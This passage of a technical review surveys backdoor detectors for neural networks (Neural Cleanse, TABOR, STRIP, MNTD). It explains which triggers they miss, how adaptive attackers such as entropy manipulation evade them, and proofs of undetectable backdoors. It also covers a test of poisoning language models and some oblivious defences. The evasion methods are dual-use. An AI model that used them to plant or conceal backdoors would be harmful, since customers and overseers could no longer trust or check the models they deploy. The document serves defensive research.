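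Nafez and colleagues' adaptation also leaves out an important part of Neural Cleanse, the search for one pattern that works on many inputs. They optimised a separate change for each recording, and a small tailored change may be enough to produce an ordinary word as well as the attacker's. Searching for a shared pattern might rank the attacker's word higher, but at the 14.6 seconds per label that Neural Cleanse needed on YouTube Face, 20,000 searches would take more than three days.

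For STRIP, they assumed that the defender knows the trigger covers a single word. They added random noise to one word at a time, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured the entropy of the words the model wrote in that position. Across 30 triggered recordings, the average entropy was 0.92 for words with the trigger and 0.99 for the others. If the trigger had dominated the output, the entropy for words with the trigger would have been close to zero. The added noise may have hidden the trigger, which is itself a burst of noise. Mixing in other speech, as Gao and colleagues did, might give a different result.

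## Which kinds of backdoor do the detectors miss, and why?

STRIP misses backdoors whose triggers stop working when the input is blended with other inputs, as echoes and voice changes often do. Other backdoors break the assumption that all triggered inputs receive the same label, that the trigger works on inputs from every class, or that one mask and one pattern can describe the trigger. Converting a network to a more compact number format before use can also make a detector fail, even when the trigger is a plain white square.

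### When each class has its own target

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that makes the network assign that label to images from all the other classes. In a ten-label all-to-all attack, the trigger produces any given label for images from only one of the nine other classes, so it succeeds on about 11% of images from those nine. The search requires 99%, so it has to find a larger pattern, as it would in a clean network. Even if the backdoor made labels easier to reach, it would do so for all ten, and the outlier rule would have no clean majority to compare them with.

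STRIP fails because the prediction still depends on the image. Suppose a triggered 3, which the attacker wants labeled 4, is blended with a clean 5. With the trigger present, the 3 is evidence for label 4 and the 5 is evidence for label 6, so the network's prediction is likely to be uncertain, as it is for a blend of two clean digits.

Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares the AUCs with their results for small all-to-one triggers.

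| Detector | MNIST, all-to-one | MNIST, all-to-all | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 92.4% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 52.3% |
| STRIP, averaged over the training set | 85.1% | 62.6% | 85.6% | 50% or less |
| MNTD without Trojaned shadow models | 61.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| MNTD | 99.8% | 99.95% | 92.0% | 98.6% |

Neural Cleanse's performance on MNIST fell from good to chance level. The CIFAR-10 result adds little because Neural Cleanse was already close to chance on all-to-one backdoors there. STRIP's AUC fell on both datasets, although the averaging procedure was unchanged.

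MNTD did better on all-to-all backdoors than on the all-to-one kind it was trained on. The version trained only on clean models also did better on them, which suggests that all-to-all backdoors change a network's answers more. This is plausible, since the network has to recognise the true class and then give a different label. On MNIST, the trigger may also have contributed, because Xu and colleagues used a four-pixel pattern in one corner for the all-to-all attack and random squares for the all-to-one attack.

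*UMD* (2023) presents a detector for arbitrary combinations of source and target classes, and argues that shadow models can't cover them all. In a ten-label network, each class can keep its label or move to one of nine others, which gives 10 billion combinations. Xu and colleagues' results show that MNTD can detect the simplest of these, a shift by one class, without training on it. They don't show whether it can detect an irregular combination that affects only three or four classes.

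TABOR compares labels with the same median rule as Neural Cleanse, so it should fail on all-to-all backdoors for the same reason. Apparently no one has published a test of this.

### When the trigger works on only some classes

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on their own CIFAR-10 network with a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger worked on 98.2% of images from seven source classes but seldom on ships or trucks. The entropy scores of 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images had visibly different distributions. A defender with some triggered images could use that difference, but under STRIP's threat model the defender has none. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP, like Neural Cleanse, appears to be ineffective against such backdoors.

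This was a fairly mild test because STRIP draws its blending images at random from the ten classes, and about seven in ten come from a source class, on which the trigger also works. With a single source class, only one in ten would, and most blends would contain a second object that the trigger doesn't affect.

Zhang and colleagues tested that harder case in *BARBIE*, using STRIP to classify whole models. For patch triggers, restricting the backdoor to one source class cut STRIP's detection rate from 97.9% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 1.4% on GTSRB. The lower rates are no higher than the false-alarm rates. On MNIST, detection fell from 99.3% to 25.4%.

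STRIP did catch one kind of source-specific backdoor, whose trigger combines ordinary features from two classes. It detected 99.0% of these models on CIFAR-100 and 93.8% on TinyImageNet, but at most 38.8% on the four smaller datasets. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

STRIP can even score an image with a source-specific trigger as cleaner than average. Xian, Wang and colleagues report in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* that their detector improved on STRIP's AUC by up to 300% against TacT, a source-specific attack. An AUC can't exceed 100%, so STRIP's was at most 33% in that case, even if "300%" means three times as high. An AUC that low means triggered images usually have higher entropy than clean ones. One possible reason is that a blended triggered image contains evidence for three labels: the true class, the target and the class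 of the image blended with it.

The 99% rule causes the difficulty for Neural Cleanse. In Gao and colleagues' network, the attacker's trigger would send only about 80% of images from the nine non-target classes to "horse", so the search would have to enlarge the pattern until it also worked on ships and trucks. With a single source class, almost all of the pattern would have to come from ordinary features of the target. *MM-BD* (2022) reports that reconstruction from all the other classes fails when most of them are not source classes. TABOR's search uses the same images, so it probably has the same weakness.

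Wang and colleagues proposed searching over pairs of source and target labels, using only images from the source class. They tested this search on one MNIST backdoor with a single source and a single target. Both detection and repair succeeded, but they left a detailed evaluation to future work.

The computation time grows quickly with the number of labels. Ten labels have 90 ordered pairs, GTSRB's 43 have 1,806, and YouTube Face's 1,283 have about 1.6 million. At 14.6 seconds per search, YouTube Face would take about 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could limit the increase to a factor of log N for N labels. YouTube Face would then take a little over two days, with a base-2 logarithm.

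A pairwise search is also more likely to raise false alarms. Getting a network to classify cats as dogs takes a smaller change than getting it to classify every class as dogs, so some pairs in a clean network have small triggers too. If the trigger norms of GTSRB's 1,806 clean pairs followed a normal distribution, about 41 would be small enough to push the anomaly index above the usual threshold of 2.

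To deal with this, *UMD* raises the threshold as the number of pairs grows, to about 3.2 for ten labels, and checks whether a pattern found for one pair also works for others. An attacker's trigger normally works for all of the backdoor's pairs, but a pattern that exploits a natural weakness between cats and dogs is unlikely to make the model classify ships as trucks. In tests on several kinds of backdoor, *UMD* was on average at least 17% more accurate on CIFAR-10, 4% on GTSRB and 8% on Imagenette than five earlier detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MNTD.

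### When no fixed pattern describes the trigger

The formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ changes the value at each pixel position by a fixed rule, so if two images have the same value at a position, they still have the same value there after the attacker adds the trigger.

A warping trigger breaks this rule because it bends the image slightly, so each position takes its value from somewhere nearby. Suppose two images both have the value 0.5 at one position, but the neighbouring pixel is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Warping can change the 0.5 to 0.2 in one image and to 0.8 in the other, which no single mask and pattern can do.

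Only some photo filters fit the formula. A filter that fades every colour towards beige fits exactly, with the same mask value everywhere. A filter that increases contrast doesn't, because it widens the gap between light and dark values, while the formula multiplies that gap by 1 − m, which is never more than 1. Even when a filter fits, its mask covers the whole image and may be too large for Neural Cleanse to detect.

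Sample-specific triggers can evade both Neural Cleanse and STRIP. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, a second network generates a new trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. Neural Cleanse searches for a shared pattern, which this attack doesn't use. STRIP blends the image with others, so the trigger no longer matches the picture around it.

The table gives averages over the four smaller datasets in *BARBIE*. Each cell shows the share of Trojaned models detected, followed by the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

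| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, for comparison | 9.6% / 6.2% | 77.5% / 3.7% | 61.0% / 38.0% |
| Photo filter | 6.9% / 5.7% | 53.6% / 5.6% | 66.2% / 33.5% |
| Sample-specific, one target label | 7.0% / 2.8% | 6.5% / 4.9% | 51.8% / 47.8% |
| Sample-specific, all-to-all | 8.8% / 4.4% | 1.0% / 3.3% | 58.3% / 41.4% |

STRIP's drop on sample-specific triggers fits the explanation above. Its average on filter triggers combines very different results across datasets. It detected more than 95% of the models on MNIST and GTSRB, 22.5% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNette. Some filters evidently still work as triggers after blending, at least in some networks.

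Neural Cleanse's results don't isolate the effect of trigger type, because it also missed most of the models with ordinary patch triggers. The dataset sometimes matters more than the kind of backdoor. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse detected none of the models with patch triggers but 85.9% of those Trojaned with Narcissus, the correct-label attack. On the other three datasets, it detected about 6% of the Narcissus models.

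Other recent papers also report that distributed triggers are a problem for Neural Cleanse. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says the method is effective against patches but liable to miss blended and warped triggers. *CLIP-Inspector* concludes that Neural Cleanse can't separate clean from Trojaned CLIP models.

But the trigger sizes in *CLIP-Inspector* suggest that the search does pick up something. The sizes for the other labels in this table are estimates that assume the reported differences are relative to those labels' average size.

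| Model | Reconstructed size, target label | Reconstructed size, other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,875 | 17,354 |
| Blended trigger | 575 | 20,204 |
| Warping trigger | 4,896 | 18,049 |

The search found a far smaller pattern for the blended trigger's target label than for the same label in a clean model. For the warping trigger, the pattern was about half the size of the one for the clean model, although no mask and pattern can reproduce a warp. The backdoor may also respond to patterns the attacker never used, as in the Trojan Attack networks. Whether a defender could detect the warping backdoor this way depends on how much pattern sizes vary between clean models.

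### Do MNTD's training triggers cover these cases?

MNTD's shadow models include no source-specific backdoors, sample-specific triggers or warps. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't capture every kind of Trojan and suggest adding new kinds to the training set as they appear, which helps only once the defender knows about them.

The tests on unfamiliar triggers don't show whether meta-classifiers can detect other types of trigger either. The apples, hearts and watermarks were new shapes, but each was still a fixed mask with a fixed pattern. *MM-BD* warns that meta-classifiers may fail when the attacker's type of trigger is missing from the training pool.

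In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MNTD did no worse on photo filters or on patches limited to one source class than on ordinary patches. With the source-class patches, it detected 64.9% of Trojaned models and wrongly flagged 34.5% of clean ones. Its best result on these backdoors was on ImageNette, where it detected 86.8% and wrongly flagged 12.1%. So MNTD does not necessarily fail on an unfamiliar type of backdoor, but it did little better than guessing on sample-specific triggers with one target label.

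These tests are weak evidence of how much the training triggers matter, because MNTD also performed poorly on the patches it was trained to detect. A better test would add sample-specific backdoors to the shadow models and measure whether detection improved.

### When the network runs on 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, then quantise it, which means rounding its weights to 8 bits or fewer to make it faster and smaller. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, report that 8-bit quantisation cut the detection rate of five defences to 0%, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

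Pandey and Ye tested the five defences, which include Neural Cleanse and STRIP but not TABOR or MNTD, on two Trojaned ResNet-18 networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB. Each network had a 3-by-3 white square as its trigger. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and the other four defences detected neither. Neural Cleanse therefore accounts for the whole fall in the detection rate, from 2 out of 10 to 0 out of 10.

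The study includes little about STRIP, which had already failed at full precision. According to the published procedure, each defence received the model and a set of clean images. If so, STRIP had no triggered images to detect.

For Neural Cleanse, the reconstructed sizes on CIFAR-10 help to explain the failure:

| Precision | Target label's norm | Median norm | MAD | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
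| 32-bit | 215.6 | 282.1 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| 8-bit | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0 | Undefined |
| 4-bit, simulated | 222.9 | 246.1 | 33.9 | 0.5 |

In the 8-bit network, the search returned the same norm for every label. Pandey and Ye think that rounding creates flat regions in the loss, which lead every search to the same poor solution. They say this solution still produces the required labels, but that is hard to believe. The 8-bit network had the same accuracy and attack success rate as the original, to a tenth of a percentage point, yet the original needed patterns many times larger.

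According to the simpler explanation in *TRGE* (2024), the rounding operation blocks the gradients. Without them, the search can't identify which changes bring an image closer to a label. Only the size penalty still affects the search, and it shrinks the mask in the same way for every label.

The 4-bit results support this. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 4 bits but stored and processed them as 32-bit numbers, so gradients could still pass through the network. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on GTSRB despite the coarser rounding. It missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the rounding had also cut the network's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

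Even at full precision, the reconstructed trigger was at least eight times larger than necessary, because the attacker's white square has a norm of 9, or 27 if each colour channel counts separately. The study tested only one Trojaned network per dataset and reported no results for clean networks, so it shows that quantisation can disable Neural Cleanse but not how often it does.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantisation. This works for a customer who has the original weights, unless the attacker has planted a backdoor that stays inactive until quantisation. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) explains that in such attacks the full-precision network behaves like a clean one even when the trigger is present, so a detector has nothing to find.

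The defender then has to examine the rounded network. *TRGE* proposes estimating the missing gradients. Another option is to store the 8-bit weights as 32-bit numbers without changing their rounded values, as Pandey and Ye did for 4-bit weights. This should let the defender compute gradients while keeping any backdoor that the rounding activated. STRIP and MNTD need no gradients from the suspect network, so the missing gradients should not affect them.

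### Detected, missed and untested

The table combines these results with the earlier tests on images and speech. "Detected" means that in at least one test, the method either reached an AUC of 90% or more or caught at least 90% of Trojaned models or triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less. The method may still be unreliable, since it often did badly in other tests on the same kind of backdoor. "Missed" means that the standard method met neither threshold in any test, and "untested" means that no test gave a usable result.

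| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | STRIP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, one target label | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Faint fixed pattern over the whole input | Detected (speech only) | Untested | Detected | Detected |
| All-to-all, fixed trigger | Missed | Untested | Missed | Detected |
| Source-specific patch | Missed (pairwise search found one) | Untested | Missed | Missed |
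| Photo filter over the whole image | Missed | Untested | Detected (some datasets) | Missed |
| Sample-specific trigger | Missed | Untested | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed patch in an 8-bit network | Missed | Untested | Untested | Untested |

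## Can an attacker who knows the detector stay hidden?

All four detectors are public, so an attacker can study them before building a model. In most tests, researchers ignore this and plant backdoors by standard methods, then check whether the detector finds them. Sahabandu (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, points out that output-based detectors assume a static attacker with no prior knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector.

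A detection rate measured against fixed attacks is an average over the models the researchers trained, but an attacker needs only one model that passes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the models Trojaned in a certain way and misses the rest at random. An attacker who trains ten such models has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one gets through, and can find out which by running a copy of the detector.

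Even defenders who test adaptive attacks tend to overestimate their defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an ordinary network. The designers had all attempted adaptive tests, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, so they had to tailor the attack to each one. A detector that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore fail against another.

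### Equalising STRIP's entropies

To get round STRIP's entropy threshold, Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give clean and triggered images similar entropy scores, an attack they call entropy manipulation. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, and accuracy on clean images was only slightly lower, at 86.61% compared with 87.34% for an ordinary Trojaned network with the same trigger.

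The scores for clean and triggered images overlapped, so the threshold no longer separated them. If the two sets of scores had been identical, a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images would have rejected only 1% of triggered ones.

Gao and colleagues reply that a defender could still notice the manipulation. After it, clean images always scored above 3.0 bits, compared with an average of 1.11 bits in the ordinary Trojaned network. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and Gao and colleagues saw the same on GTSRB.

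The reply is convincing for this network. A prediction split evenly between the two objects in a blend has an entropy of 1 bit, while 3 bits corresponds to an even split among eight labels. Blending two pictures seems unlikely to make a clean ten-label network that uncertain.

The reply is much weaker as a general defence, because the defender has to know which scores are typical. In the five original tests, the average clean score ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 bits, depending on the dataset and network. The shape of the distribution is a poor guide too, since even unmanipulated scores are only roughly Gaussian. The defender can't use the suspect model's own clean scores as a reference either, because the attacker has manipulated them.

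The defender would therefore need clean networks trained for the same task. But Gao and colleagues present STRIP's lack of reference models as an advantage, and they remark that a user able to train such models might as well train the real one. They also tested only one form of manipulation, and their results don't show that a model must have unusually high scores to escape the threshold.

### A detector with random parts

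In tests by Xu and colleagues, an attacker who knew the queries and meta-classifier weights of the basic version of MNTD could always make a Trojaned model pass, with negligible loss of accuracy and attack success.

The defender could keep the queries and weights secret, but a secret that stays the same for years may leak. Xu and colleagues instead propose MNTD-robust, which creates a new secret when it is time to test a model:

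1. Draw every weight θ of the meta-classifier at random from a normal distribution, and leave the weights fixed.
2. Tune only the ten queries on the shadow models, so that the random meta-classifier gives Trojaned models high scores and clean ones low scores.
3. Send the tuned queries to the suspect model and score its answers with the same random meta-classifier.

The loss is the same as in ordinary query tuning, but θ stays fixed during optimisation. Tuning can still work because the queries alone contain thousands of adjustable values. Even an attacker who knows the whole procedure can't calculate the score that a future random draw will give.

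The defender can reuse the shadow models, so a new draw should take only about two minutes on MNIST. Xu and colleagues say one draw can work for a whole batch of models, provided the attacker doesn't learn it. A website that tells uploaders whether their models passed would weaken this protection, since uploaders would learn something about the current draw from each result.

"Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis" tests MNTD-robust by assuming that the attacker also makes a random draw and trains a model to evade the resulting version of the detector. It then checks whether the model also evades the defender's version. The table gives the AUC.

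| Task and trigger | Basic MNTD, ordinary attack | MNTD-robust, ordinary attack | MNTD-robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 99.8% | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, whole image | 99.99% | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 92.0% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whole image (blended) | 95.5% | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Speech, small (short noise) | 99.9% | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Speech, blended | 99.8% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
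| Electricity readings, short | 98.1% | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Electricity readings, whole record | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.8% |
| Film reviews | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

Under the adaptive attack, the average AUC of MNTD-robust fell from 96.2% to 89.0%. That is still far better than the basic version, but the detection rate would fall more sharply than the AUC. Under the normal approximation used for the image results, the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate would fall from 97% to 52% for small MNIST triggers and from 41% to 25% for blended CIFAR-10 triggers.

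Xu and colleagues say that the adaptive attack sometimes makes a model easier to detect, but it lowered the AUC of MNTD-robust on all nine tasks. MNTD-robust's AUC under adaptive attack is higher only when compared with basic MNTD's under ordinary attack, and only for small CIFAR-10 triggers and film reviews. Xu and colleagues also devised both the detector and the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders' tests of their own defenses were incomplete.

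*SGBA* (2021) concludes that an attacker who knows how the two reconstruction methods, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, search for a trigger can probably keep both from finding the real one.

### What "undetectable" means

A defender can respond to each of these attacks with a better detector, and the attacker can then adapt again. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether an attacker could end this cycle. In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a loan classifier. The supplier could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

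Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h. The attacker's produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, with which the attacker can slightly change any input so that h̃ classifies it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, where D = 1 means that the test flags the model. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

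The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. If a detector catches 95% of Trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones, the difference is 0.90. With an undetectable backdoor, the two rates are almost equal at every threshold, so the AUC is about 50%.

The definition comes in two strengths: black-box, where the test sees only the model's outputs, and white-box, where it also receives every weight.

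Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like the original.

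The white-box result covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker uses the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about hidden clusters in random graphs cannot be solved efficiently.

### What the theorem implies for each detector

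MNTD is an efficient black-box test, so the theorem applies to it directly. Its AUC on such backdoors would be close to 50%, however many queries it used. Adding examples of the same backdoor to the shadow models wouldn't help, because the resulting detector would still be an efficient black-box test.

Neural Cleanse and TABOR use gradients, which a black-box test doesn't have, but they still can't reconstruct a working trigger for the signature backdoor. Even with all the weights, no efficient search can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, unless the searcher has the key. Someone who inspects the network in another way may still find the backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is easy to discover in the weights.

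STRIP differs because the attacker eventually gives it a triggered input. The theorem doesn't rule out recognising that input, because the definition of undetectability gives the tester only the model. STRIP would probably still miss it, because a signature has to be exact and blending the image with another would normally invalidate it. The predictions would then vary as they do for a clean image. A backdoor that survived blending would be easier for STRIP to catch.

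Other theory does address recognising triggered inputs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a result by Christiano and colleagues in which an attacker chooses the backdoored function and a defender must flag the trigger when it arrives. The defender can do this efficiently if the function comes from a class that is efficiently learnable from examples. Under a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence exists for the much larger class of all functions that reasonably small circuits can compute.

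### Extending the proofs to deep networks

The 2022 white-box result left open whether an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in the deep networks that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports a proof that an attacker can do so in pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that a faint pattern in random data is hard to find. It also reports that Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, where guessing scores 0.

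Eggen and colleagues object that this proof compares the backdoored network with the original network after random noise has been added to its weights, not with the original network itself. The proof shows that a detector can't tell noise with a backdoor from noise alone, but a detector might still be able to tell the backdoored network from one that came straight from training.

The reply is that a noisy network without a backdoor is still clean, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. That is reasonable if the detector only has to decide whether a backdoor exists. But if unexplained noise in the weights were recognisable, a cautious customer could reject any model that had it, since an honest supplier has little reason to add it. The backdoored networks were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a customer with a good reference model might notice.

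Eggen and colleagues present an attack on deep image classifiers, but only conjecture that it is undetectable. They tried five defences, including Neural Cleanse, and none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks. Even a defender who has unlimited computing power and sees every weight gains at most a small advantage in detecting the backdoor. The bound on this advantage is roughly √(m/n), where the first layer reduces n input values to m. If the first layer shrinks the input a hundredfold, the bound is about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

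The theorem requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. Unlike a Trojan with a target label, its backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help a forbidden image pass as a harmless one.

Bogdanov and colleagues also found a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions. Its backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the backdoor provides.

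### Why poisoning doesn't produce such backdoors

The undetectable backdoors require the attacker to design the model or its random numbers. Most backdoors used to test the four detectors come from poisoned training data, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that poisoning probably can't make a backdoor undetectable. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse misses a white-square trigger on GTSRB, and a better detector could find it.

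Kaneko proves a related limit on poisoning that applies when information about the trigger enters training only through the labels. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise the trigger with some number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number could repeat the training and get a model that recognises it equally well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

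Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first two rows of the table, each input is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger is a secret rule about them. The other rows use published attacks on text. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 trigger examples. Accuracy is the average of the shares of triggered and ordinary inputs classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

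| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is 512 or more | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with wrap-around at 1,024, is 512 or more | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The second rule resembles a problem used in cryptography. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them. They did no better than guessing on new inputs, so the attacker failed, and the defender failed too.

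The proof assumes that the defender has enough labelled examples of the trigger to repeat the attacker's training, but a typical customer has none. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule of a known backdoor rather than detecting whether a model has one. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and MNTD have to work without triggered inputs, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

Trigger reconstruction can sometimes supply the missing examples. Kaneko used Piccolo, a reconstruction method for text, on models whose trigger required one or more strings to appear together. For one or two strings, Piccolo's examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000.

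An attacker who supplies the finished model doesn't have to rely on poisoning. Kaneko's theorem protects a customer against an attacker who can influence only the labels, so it doesn't cover the supplier in the bank example, who controls everything.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to treat every model as suspect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

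Further training can fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent. Unlearning, the repair used with Neural Cleanse, would have no effect on such a network, even if the defender had the right trigger.

A defender can also add random noise to each input several times and average the predictions. This blocks triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to block it makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious model can give wrong answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, so averaging over those inputs still gives a wrong answer.

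The paper's own method queries the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one. The paper illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. If the errors are independent, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

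The same approach works for a model that should predict a nearly linear quantity. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the model on them and extends the straight line through the two outputs to x*. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs to pass the customer's tests, so the attacker can't have corrupted its outputs on many of them. The defender repeats the process and takes the median of the resulting predictions.

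This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, n. However, it magnifies the model's errors. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 input values, that is 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final prediction.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have proofs for tasks close to a polynomial and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can nearly solve. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the task, not the model. Recognising photographs or spoken words has no known structure as simple as a straight line, so these proofs don't yet provide a defence for the models that the four detectors are meant to check.

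Xu and colleagues argue for testing models first rather than repairing every one, because most models are clean and unnecessary repairs take computing time and can reduce accuracy. This works for backdoors that a detector can find, but a customer who waits for detection would never repair a model with an undetectable backdoor.

A customer who needs a supplier only for its computers could prevent the problem by requiring proof that the supplier followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that this proof must cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the code, for example by having the customer supply them. Requiring proof would also make training considerably more expensive, and it helps a customer much less if they rely on the supplier to decide how to train the model.
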